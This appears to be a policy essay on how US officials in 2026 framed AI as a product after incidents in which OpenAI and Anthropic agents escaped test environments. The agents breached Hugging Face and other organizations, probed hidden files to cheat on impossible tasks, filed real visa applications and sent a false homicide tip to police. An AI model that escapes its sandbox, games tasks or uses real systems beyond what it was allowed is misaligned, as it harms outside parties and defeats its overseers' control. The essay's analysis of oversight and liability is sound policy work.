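- **Missed warnings.** In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some agents getting online. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.
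- **Impossible tasks.** According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22 percent, yet 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board came from this group.
- **Rewards for cheating.** The main model came out of a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. OpenAI says that the training reinforced this behavior, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in the tests.

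These mistakes support the officials' view that the company was responsible, but they don't make the agents ordinary tools. A calculator displays an error message when it has to divide by zero, whereas OpenAI's agents kept going and broke into another company. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

### Anthropic's breaches and the government websites

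On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic had meant to disable internet access in these tests, so human error had again given the models an unintended opportunity.

OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had also probed US government websites, and the Associated Press reported that the company paused training its latest models. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* also mentions an Australian government site.

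Anthropic then searched more of its records. It found nothing else as serious as the summer's breaches, but it found cases where its models had used real websites in ways it had not intended. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. A State Department official confirms in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) that the department processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems.

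PJ Media also describes a model that could not open a practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there.

The false tip that Philadelphia police received about an unsolved homicide came from the same kind of testing. Anthropic said that Claude seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. A spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, and the police didn't hear about it until 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. If the filter had missed it, detectives could have spent much of that time looking for a suspect who didn't exist.

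### What officials said, September and October 2026

In mid-September, David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, gave one of the bluntest versions of the official argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of "real dangers" from AI, and both he and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted the industry to slow down. Sacks replied, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He thought companies should make their products safe or step aside for people who could. He also called the public's fear a "panic" and said he believed the risks were manageable.

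His advice is reasonable for a company that knows it can't control a model, but it depends on the developer knowing beforehand whether it is in control. OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents and found out it was wrong only after they had escaped.

In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Kratsios talked about testing models and about law enforcement against "harmful uses". Jay Clayton spoke to CNBC a week later, before Trump confirmed him as AI czar. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he rejected a pause and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. He compared AI to aviation, where the government had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time".

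The comparison is good, but it supports stricter rules than Clayton proposed. The government certifies an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, and federal investigators examine crashes whether or not anyone sues. Trump's June order, by contrast, says it does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models.

On 9 October, after the news about the visa applications, the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm and prevent a repetition. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes their warning that delay and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but the leaders did not specify a penalty. They accepted that an AI system can cause an incident without a malicious user, and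 made the company responsible for dealing with it.

On 17 October, Clayton said of AI products that hack government or private websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk. He rejected the idea that a system's autonomy excuses the company that made it. He also said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, and that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat".

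Clayton called AI a product and admitted that it can do things its maker did not intend, but he still seemed to worry most about rival countries and spies. A day earlier, he had told CNBC that AI "amplifies" existing cyber threats. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that he cited the arrest of an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room, and that he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors to stay ahead of.

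### Scott Kupor's interview of 12 October

Kupor gave the fullest account of how the administration would treat AI as a product. In the CNBC interview that MeriTalk summarizes, he said the goal was to keep winning and to do so responsibly, and he made these points:

- **Testing.** Developers must make sure that their products are safe before release and tell the government when problems arise.
- **Outside verification.** The government would not "just going to sit around" until companies reported that they had done their work. Independent auditors might report to a company's board, while officials kept the power to check compliance and enforce it.
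- **Liability.** Existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility already apply to AI developers.
- **Control.** Kupor acknowledged concerns about controlling more capable systems, but expected safeguards to develop along with the technology. He would not speculate about why some executives sound more worried than others, but reminded any who doubt they can control their products of their legal duties.
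- **Competition.** "There is no magical kill switch somewhere," he said, because rivals would continue even if the United States slowed down.
- **Data centers.** Companies should deal with complaints about electricity and water now, for instance by providing their own power.

By "kill switch," Kupor meant a way to stop AI development in every country at once, whereas people who worry about losing control of AI usually mean a way to shut down a runaway system. He was right that nobody has the kind he described, but whether a company can reliably stop its own agents is a separate question.

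His proposal for outside verification goes well beyond trusting the companies. An independent auditor might have asked why OpenAI had not investigated the message board in May. His emphasis on testing before release fits the incidents less well, because the agents escaped during tests and OpenAI never intended to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A car or a medicine is usually safest for the public during testing, when few people are exposed to it, but an AI agent tested with weakened safeguards can be more dangerous than the version the company sells.

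The same problem affects liability, because American product-liability law mainly covers products that a company sells or supplies to others. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for negligence, and the missed warnings in May would help its case. But the court would judge how OpenAI ran a test, not whether it sold a defective product.

In a separate interview, Kupor said that the Force would coordinate with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Force would focus less on assessing the most capable models than on standards based on existing criminal and civil law. Legal experts cited in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* cautioned that legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind.

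### Whom the official responses hold responsible

By early November, the administration had four main responses, and they made different assumptions about who causes the harm.

| Response | Treated as the actor | What officials want |
|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry, public by the end of September | The organizations that build or test AI | Information about agents that escaped from tests |
| White House accord, 29 September | The companies that signed | Internal controls, outside auditors and independent board oversight |
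| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Companies, foreign rivals and, to some extent, the models | Incident reports, a study of the risks and recommendations to Trump |
| Justice Department task force, 5 November | Foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters | Protection of American AI from "bad actors" |

The FTC inquiry is the most directly connected to the incidents. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that it covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and concerns agents that escaped their testing environments. METR's inclusion is striking because it helped explain the Hugging Face attack and did not build the agents. In early October, the companies expected formal demands for information within weeks. Andrew Ferguson, who opened the inquiry as FTC chairman, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he is investigating two companies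 whose cooperation the Force needs.

Trump signed the accord with Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk on the day he renamed AI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or timetable. The Czech news site iDNES.cz lists four commitments: strong internal controls to monitor what the AI can do, internal teams for this work, cooperation with outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams.

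The Super Intelligence Force has no budget or legal powers of its own, so it depends on agencies such as the FTC for enforcement. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the Force must describe the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days and determine what the federal government is responsible for. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days are counted from Trump's announcement. Stan counts from the Force's first official meeting on 15 October, when it adopted its charter, and gets a due date of 12 February.

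At that meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and related uses, and "model control and accountability". The last subject puts loss of control on the official agenda alongside dangers that officials had discussed for longer. The advisers could still reduce it to a question of which company should pay. Sacks, who leads them, had said in September that fears about loss of control were overblown, but the study will also draw on outside experts, including Nobel laureates.

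The Force also assigned Emil Michael to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. According to a White House account, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

The Justice Department again described the threat as misuse. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the attorney general said his task force would keep American AI from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", and the department promised to guard against "malicious SI actors". That phrase could describe an AI system, but every actor the department listed was a state, a criminal organization, or a person or company engaged in fraud. Like the criminal section of Trump's June cybersecurity order,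 this approach would help if a criminal stole OpenAI's model and used it to attack Hugging Face, but in July nobody had stolen or manipulated the model.

### The December meeting

On 3 December, members of the Force met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on dates that the original document lacked. SpaceX attended, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of the deadlines:

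- **31 December 2026.** Each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies will also announce how they plan to put internal controls in place.
- **31 January 2027.** Minimum internal standards for those controls will be ready. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet to review whether they are complying with the accord.

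The controls must monitor the "alignment of models around critical areas" so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is unusually direct for an official text. The White House was asking companies to watch for models that behave unexpectedly, and the sentence mentions no criminal or foreign government. The requirement would apply to both the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications.

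A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day has only 31 days before its board committee is due to meet. In that time, an auditor could check whether OpenAI now has a rule for reporting unauthorized message boards, but finding out whether its agents would build another one would probably take longer. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client. Auditors of company accounts face the same conflict, but they work under laws that set professional standards and punish fraud.

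### Can liability prevent harm that nobody intended?

Describing AI as a product has advantages after an accident. The victim doesn't have to prove that an AI system intended anything, or settle what intention means for a machine. A company also can't escape blame by saying that its agents acted alone. This matters because OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for itself "and for the world", which could make a failure in one company's laboratory sound like a general misfortune.

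A company that expects to pay for accidents will take more care, but only if victims can find out who caused the harm. Suppose a company can spend $3 million to isolate its tests better, which would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The precaution prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a company that always had to pay for its accidents would take it. But if victims can trace only one in four accidents to the company, the precaution saves it just $2.5 million in expected damages, and a company that cared only about money would skip it.

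The 2026 incidents suggest that tracing unauthorized actions to the AI agents responsible is a serious problem. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack four days later and notified Hugging Face. Anthropic found the visa applications by reading its own transcripts, months after some of them had reached the State Department. A company that kept fewer records or looked less carefully might not have discovered what its agents had done.

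Mandatory reporting would help with this, but it can conflict with liability, because a company that reports an accident gives its victims evidence to use in court. Aviation again offers a possible solution. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a program run by NASA have usually avoided penalties, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Officials could similarly go easier on companies that promptly report near misses and punish those that hide them. The Force's statement of 9 October threatened companies that hide near misses but offered nothing to companies that promptly report them.

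Small incidents are also hard to deal with through the courts. The State Department lost almost nothing from 20 incomplete forms, so it has little reason to sue. Yet a form sent to the wrong website can reveal the same fault as a break-in while doing much less harm. OpenAI had such a warning in May, but nobody outside the company had yet suffered any known harm, so a lawsuit would have made no sense.

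Someone who sees AI as an agent would therefore want to intervene before there is a victim. OpenAI has begun to do this. It says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access, monitoring the agents' written reasoning more closely, and setting stricter requirements for alignment throughout a model's development. A government could require these measures for tests as well as products and still hold the company liable.

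### The officials' reply about rivals

Critics of the industry wanted more than this. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, accused Anthropic and OpenAI in September of "gambling with our lives" by developing AI that improves itself. Sacks answered that China will race ahead if American companies "just pause all development". Clayton took a similar view in early October, telling the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by AFP, that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that falling behind would increase the risks from adversaries and that being first would help the country address them.

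This is a serious objection to an American pause. OpenAI expects other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon. If the United States paused, it might have less advanced AI to defend itself with. A pause also wouldn't stop a foreign company from running a careless test.

But the objection doesn't apply equally to every safeguard. An American company can keep its agents off the internet during a test without waiting for China to do the same. This would also protect the company itself, since the July agents took over part of OpenAI's own research network. Slowing down doesn't have to mean stopping all development either. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs after the attack while it improved its security, and it now says it will pace its development of new capabilities when its safeguards need time to catch up.

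## How does the framing fit with talk of AGI and "Super Intelligence"?

Officials can predict extraordinarily capable AI, even AGI, and still think of it as a tool without contradicting themselves. Trump came close to this on 29 September 2026, when he declared in an order that AI deserves the name "Super Intelligence" and also described it as something that helps Americans achieve more.

### Capability, timing and independence

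Predictions about advanced AI can concern what the systems will be able to do, when, or how much they will do without human direction. A very capable system can still have little autonomy, as Feng and colleagues argued. An official could therefore expect AGI by 2028 and still picture it as an excellent consultant who answers questions and leaves the decisions to the client.

Before September 2026, officials occasionally discussed future AI systems, but none of the examples here amounts to a forecast that AGI is near. Kratsios's remark about biological and nuclear threats from future models was about what those models might be able to do and, loosely, when. His idea of an automated biology laboratory involved AI working independently, which he welcomed. Such a system would need to be faster than a biologist but not cleverer. In the AI Forge research program, officials treated independence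 as a possible problem.

Capability and independence affect each other, because people tend to check a system less as they come to trust it. So anyone who predicts much more capable AI has some reason to expect people to supervise it less.

### What Trump ordered

Trump proposed the new name to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. According to Hindustan Times, which reproduces the order in full, he signed it a week later, a few hours after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders. The White House's official page for the order is *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Arnold & Porter's guide for companies, *What’s In A Name* (2026), identifies the order as Executive Order 14434.

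Trump opens the order by writing that American scientists named artificial intelligence 70 years ago and that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" at the time. He then replaces the name. The scientists were more ambitious than he suggests, and it isn't obvious that any system in 2026 exceeds what they envisioned. The organizers of the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, whose proposal introduced the term, conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

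Trump then wrote that frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and "increasingly amplify human ingenuity". The word "amplify" implies that people still decide what to do with the technology. Later in the same sentence, he wrote that the systems empower Americans "to achieve what was previously impossible", so people are still the ones who achieve things. He makes a strong claim about capability and a vaguer one about timing, that a new era is beginning. He says nothing in this passage about the systems acting independently, and the order does not mention risk.

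The claim that the systems do "much more than" automate parts of human intelligence fits less well with what Vance had promised workers, since it presumably means that they automate those parts too.

The order requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other public communications, as far as the law permits. They need not rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants. Trump added that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. This could be awkward for a company that writes to an agency about its AI. Arnold & Porter note that the order places no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty, but they still advise companies to think about the wording of their proposals and filings.

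An executive order cannot change a statute, so the old term remains wherever Congress used it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has announced that it is updating its communications, but its officials will have to keep using the old term in the name of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Congress chose, even as they use the new term to discuss the subject.

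### "Human-defined objectives"

For now, Trump's term "Super Intelligence" means the same thing as "artificial intelligence" in federal law. The definition is in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. Congress enacted it in January 2021, and Trump used it for "AI" in his January 2025 order.

By this definition, AI is a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that influence a real or virtual environment, for "a given set of human-defined objectives". It uses input from machines and people to perceive its surroundings, builds models from what it perceives, and uses them to work out options.

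The phrase "human-defined objectives" puts the tool framing into law, since it implies that people supply the goals. It is less clear how the phrase applies to an agent that chooses its own goals along the way. Suppose a caterer asks an agent to find cheaper eggs, and the agent sets itself smaller objectives that the caterer did not define: getting wholesale prices, then opening an account on a trade website, and then registering as a restaurant that does not exist.

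The agent probably still meets the definition, because the caterer set the main objective and the agent made decisions in pursuit of it. Congress did not require people to define every intermediate goal. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI likewise set the main objective, and the agents came up with the break-in.

The word "can" also matters, because it extends the definition to any system able to work toward human-defined objectives, whether or not it is doing so. If the caterer's agent ignored an order to stop and kept registering fake restaurants, it would still count as AI, because it could have worked toward the goal she gave it. This is useful, since a law about AI would be of little help if misbehaving systems fell outside it. The definition excludes only systems that can't pursue any goal people give them, and it is hard to see why anyone would build one.

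The definition's reference to "human-defined objectives" doesn't show that people control AI. An official who cited the phrase as a reason not to worry about loss of control would be mistaking AI's purpose for a guarantee of how it will behave.

### A spam filter counts as Super Intelligence

Under the order's definition, a modern spam filter is Super Intelligence. It has a human-defined objective, keeping junk out of the inbox. It compares each message with a model of earlier junk, predicts whether the message is junk, and decides where to put it. Claude also meets the definition, as does the filter that caught Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, if that filter worked this way. The term therefore does not distinguish the system that acted without authorization from the one that stopped it.

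"AI" was already as broad a term as "Super Intelligence", so agencies are no worse off in that respect, but they have lost the narrower meaning of "superintelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described Trump as rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and much of what they have written about it concerns control. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the modern term widely known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is largely about how people might fail to control such a machine.

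Using the same term for ordinary AI and for AI that far exceeds human abilities can cause misunderstandings. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants to ban superintelligence, but in the government's new vocabulary, her proposal sounds like a ban on even ordinary software such as spam filters. Officials could avoid this by writing "SI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task", but a phrase that long is easy to drop from a speech or headline. Conversely, if an agency announces that it has "deployed Super Intelligence in all 50 states", a reader who knows the technical term may be alarmed when the agency only means mail-sorting software.

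Officials still call the systems that worry them most "frontier models". Trump and six companies signed their safety accord on the day of the renaming. Its full title refers to Super Intelligence, but its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and its signatories want controls at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", according to Arnold & Porter. Trump's June order on cybersecurity also refers to frontier models.

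However, "frontier" describes how advanced a model is and indicates little about how independently it acts. A model two years behind the frontier can run as an agent with permission to delete files, while the best model available may only answer a student's questions about Latin grammar. A government that wanted to discuss loss of control clearly would need a term for what people let a system do, which neither "frontier model" nor "Super Intelligence" describes.

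### The same descriptions under a new name

Officials describe "super intelligence" as they described AI, as something people build, sell, use or study. On SI.gov, titled *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House presents the 2025 export order as "The American SI Stack", although Trump had not required anyone to rename earlier orders. It says the country exports its technology "from chips to models to standards". Scientists in the Genesis Mission solve problems "using super intelligence", and schools will teach "SI literacy".

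The description of AI as infrastructure also continues in talk of superintelligence. In early November, Trump wrote that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and would work with states that "want to become RICH by having them" (RadarOnline, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). "Them" seems to mean data centers, which many communities were then opposing. A data center needs land, water and planning permission, and a governor can accept or refuse one, so it is about as far from an independent mind as anything in the AI stack.

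Some of the slogans make less sense under the legal definition. On SI.gov, the White House says America is "in a race for *Super Intelligence*". If the definition covers spam filters, America has had Super Intelligence for years and doesn't need to race for it. Trump wrote that the Super Intelligence Force should ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", which implies that the country already has it. The race could be for market share, which is how Kratsios usually describes it, or for something nobody has built yet. If the race is for superintelligence in the technical sense, it matters a great deal whether the winner can control the superintelligence it builds.

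Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council has a similar ambiguity. He told governments that their future depends on "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence". If the word is taken in the administration's sense, this is his usual advice to buy and use AI. In the technical sense, he would be advising every country to adopt machines that outthink everyone in it, and a listener might reasonably ask whether people would still control them. The speech came six days before the order, so his audience did not yet have a definition of the term.

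### Why change the name?

Trump told the General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk reported.

"Artificial" can mean fake, but it can also mean made by people, as in an artificial lake. The old name, "artificial intelligence," was therefore a small reminder that people build these systems, which is the first premise of the tool framing. The new name, "Super Intelligence," implies that the systems surpass people. It is a strange choice for an administration that emphasizes the builders and users of AI, although probably few people hear either name so literally.

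White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the change slightly differently, saying the government should use a name that reflects "the full promise and opportunities of this technology". Her argument is more about promotion than accuracy. A name chosen to convey promise may suit a product, but readers of a safety report also need to know what could go wrong.

Several journalists think the renaming was meant to improve AI's reputation. Hindustan Times links it to the public backlash over jobs and electricity prices. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, calls it part of an attempt to repair an unfavorable image that voters had made clear in the midterm elections. Shamik, in *‘Accuracy in language’*, writes that Trump first suggested the name to allay concerns that AI industry leaders had raised about the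 technology's risks.

This reading is plausible but hard to prove. Trump proposed the name a week before the order, and the Quinnipiac poll that newspapers cited alongside the order came out the same day as the order. That poll can't have prompted him, though earlier ones were also unfavorable. A new name might reassure voters who dislike "AI" because they associate it with layoffs, but it might also frighten anyone who knows "superintelligence" as the word for machines that could escape human control. Neither effect is likely to be large, given how little a change of metaphor affected people's views on crime.

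In the same speech to the UN, Trump dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all" and that robots might attack people. He thus adopted the experts' term for the most dangerous kind of AI while rejecting their worry about it. He did say the government would monitor the technology and use existing law enforcement powers where necessary.

He sounded more cautious three weeks later. At a campaign rally in Arizona on 14 October, he said that the technology can sometimes become too "super" and that people need to keep an eye on it, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. The remark was about capability, but he did not explain what too much of it would lead to. He could have meant a system that gives criminals too much power or one that stops obeying people. Still, he described the technology itself as the danger, which officials had seldom done. The new name may have helped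 a little by giving him the word "super" to joke about.

### Can Trump make other people use it?

Trump soon wanted people outside the government to use the name too. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", and on 27 October he promised to ban the old term from all relevant documents "and everything else". A month later, annoyed that Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial", he announced that Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chairman Paul Atkins would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory.

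Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately explained how. The Straits Times describes several possibilities. The SEC can define terms, and it could tell public companies that a similar term would mislead investors. Its staff could also issue guidance and ask companies for an explanation when the old term appears in their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal rulemaking process, including an analysis of the cost to companies. A court might also find that the SEC was compelling speech in violation of the First Amendment.

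A mandatory term would also be awkward for the SEC, which in 2024 fined two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. Suppose a company sells software that predicts how many umbrellas a shop will need. If the SEC made the company tell investors that its product runs on Super Intelligence, the statement would be correct under the order's definition, but an investor who took the term in its ordinary sense would badly overestimate the product.

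Most of the critics in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* objected to a president telling people how to speak. Billy Binion, a reporter for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, compared Trump with the progressives he has criticized for policing language. The Democratic strategist Mike Nellis thought Trump should worry about people who can't pay their rent. Former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger said he would disregard anyone who backed the term. These complaints about free speech and priorities would apply just as well if Trump had picked a harmless name such as "computer learning". For loss of control, the relevant objection is that the term he picked already had a use.

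Elon Musk has adopted the new name, and corrected himself when he said "AI" by mistake at a White House event. The name may suit other technology leaders less. A company that has told its customers for years that it is not building superintelligence, or not yet, would have to explain why it now uses the term throughout its annual report.

### The definition due on 28 November

In the part of the order that could matter most, Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1". Kratsios also had to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence, propose matching changes to other laws, and recommend any further action by the president. Only Congress can put the definition and the related changes into law.

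No proposal appears to have become public by early December, so it is unknown whether Kratsios included autonomy in his definition. He may still have met the deadline, which fell on the Saturday after Thanksgiving, the day Trump complained about Bream and announced that the SEC would enforce his term. The order requires Kratsios to send his text to Trump but, as Arnold & Porter point out, leaves open whether anyone will publish it.

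His instructions give him little reason to. The capabilities in section 1 are amplifying ingenuity, unlocking creativity and helping Americans "across science, medicine, and nearly every other domain". The first two would be very hard to write into law, because a court can't easily measure whether a program has amplified ingenuity, and even simple tools might qualify. Usefulness in nearly every field is easier to test, and would at least exclude narrow programs such as spam filters.

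The choice of test makes a large difference to which systems the law would cover:

| System | Artificial intelligence under current law? | Useful in nearly every field? | Far better than people at nearly every intellectual task? | Chooses and carries out its own steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent that only handles invoices | Yes | No | No | Yes |
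| General-purpose agent with internet access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If Kratsios used the technical meaning of superintelligence, the new term would cover nothing that agencies have, including these systems. If he defined it as usefulness in nearly every field, it would cover the chatbot but not the invoice agent, even though only the invoice agent can pay the same bill 400 times.

Replacing the old definition with a narrower one could also unintentionally weaken reporting requirements. Suppose Congress has told an agency to publish a list of all its AI systems, and 12 of the 200 systems listed are general-purpose models. Under a new definition based on broad usefulness, the agency could stop reporting the other 188, including any specialized agents. If Congress instead kept both definitions, the agency would still report all 200 and could mark the 12 general-purpose models.

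The last column is the most useful for anyone worried about loss of control, but it would be difficult to turn into a definition of a technology. The same model can be a tool in one setting and an agent in another, so a law would have to assess each use instead of classifying the model once. That approach should suit Kratsios, who has argued from the start that the government should regulate how people use AI. He would only have to count letting AI act by itself as one of those uses.
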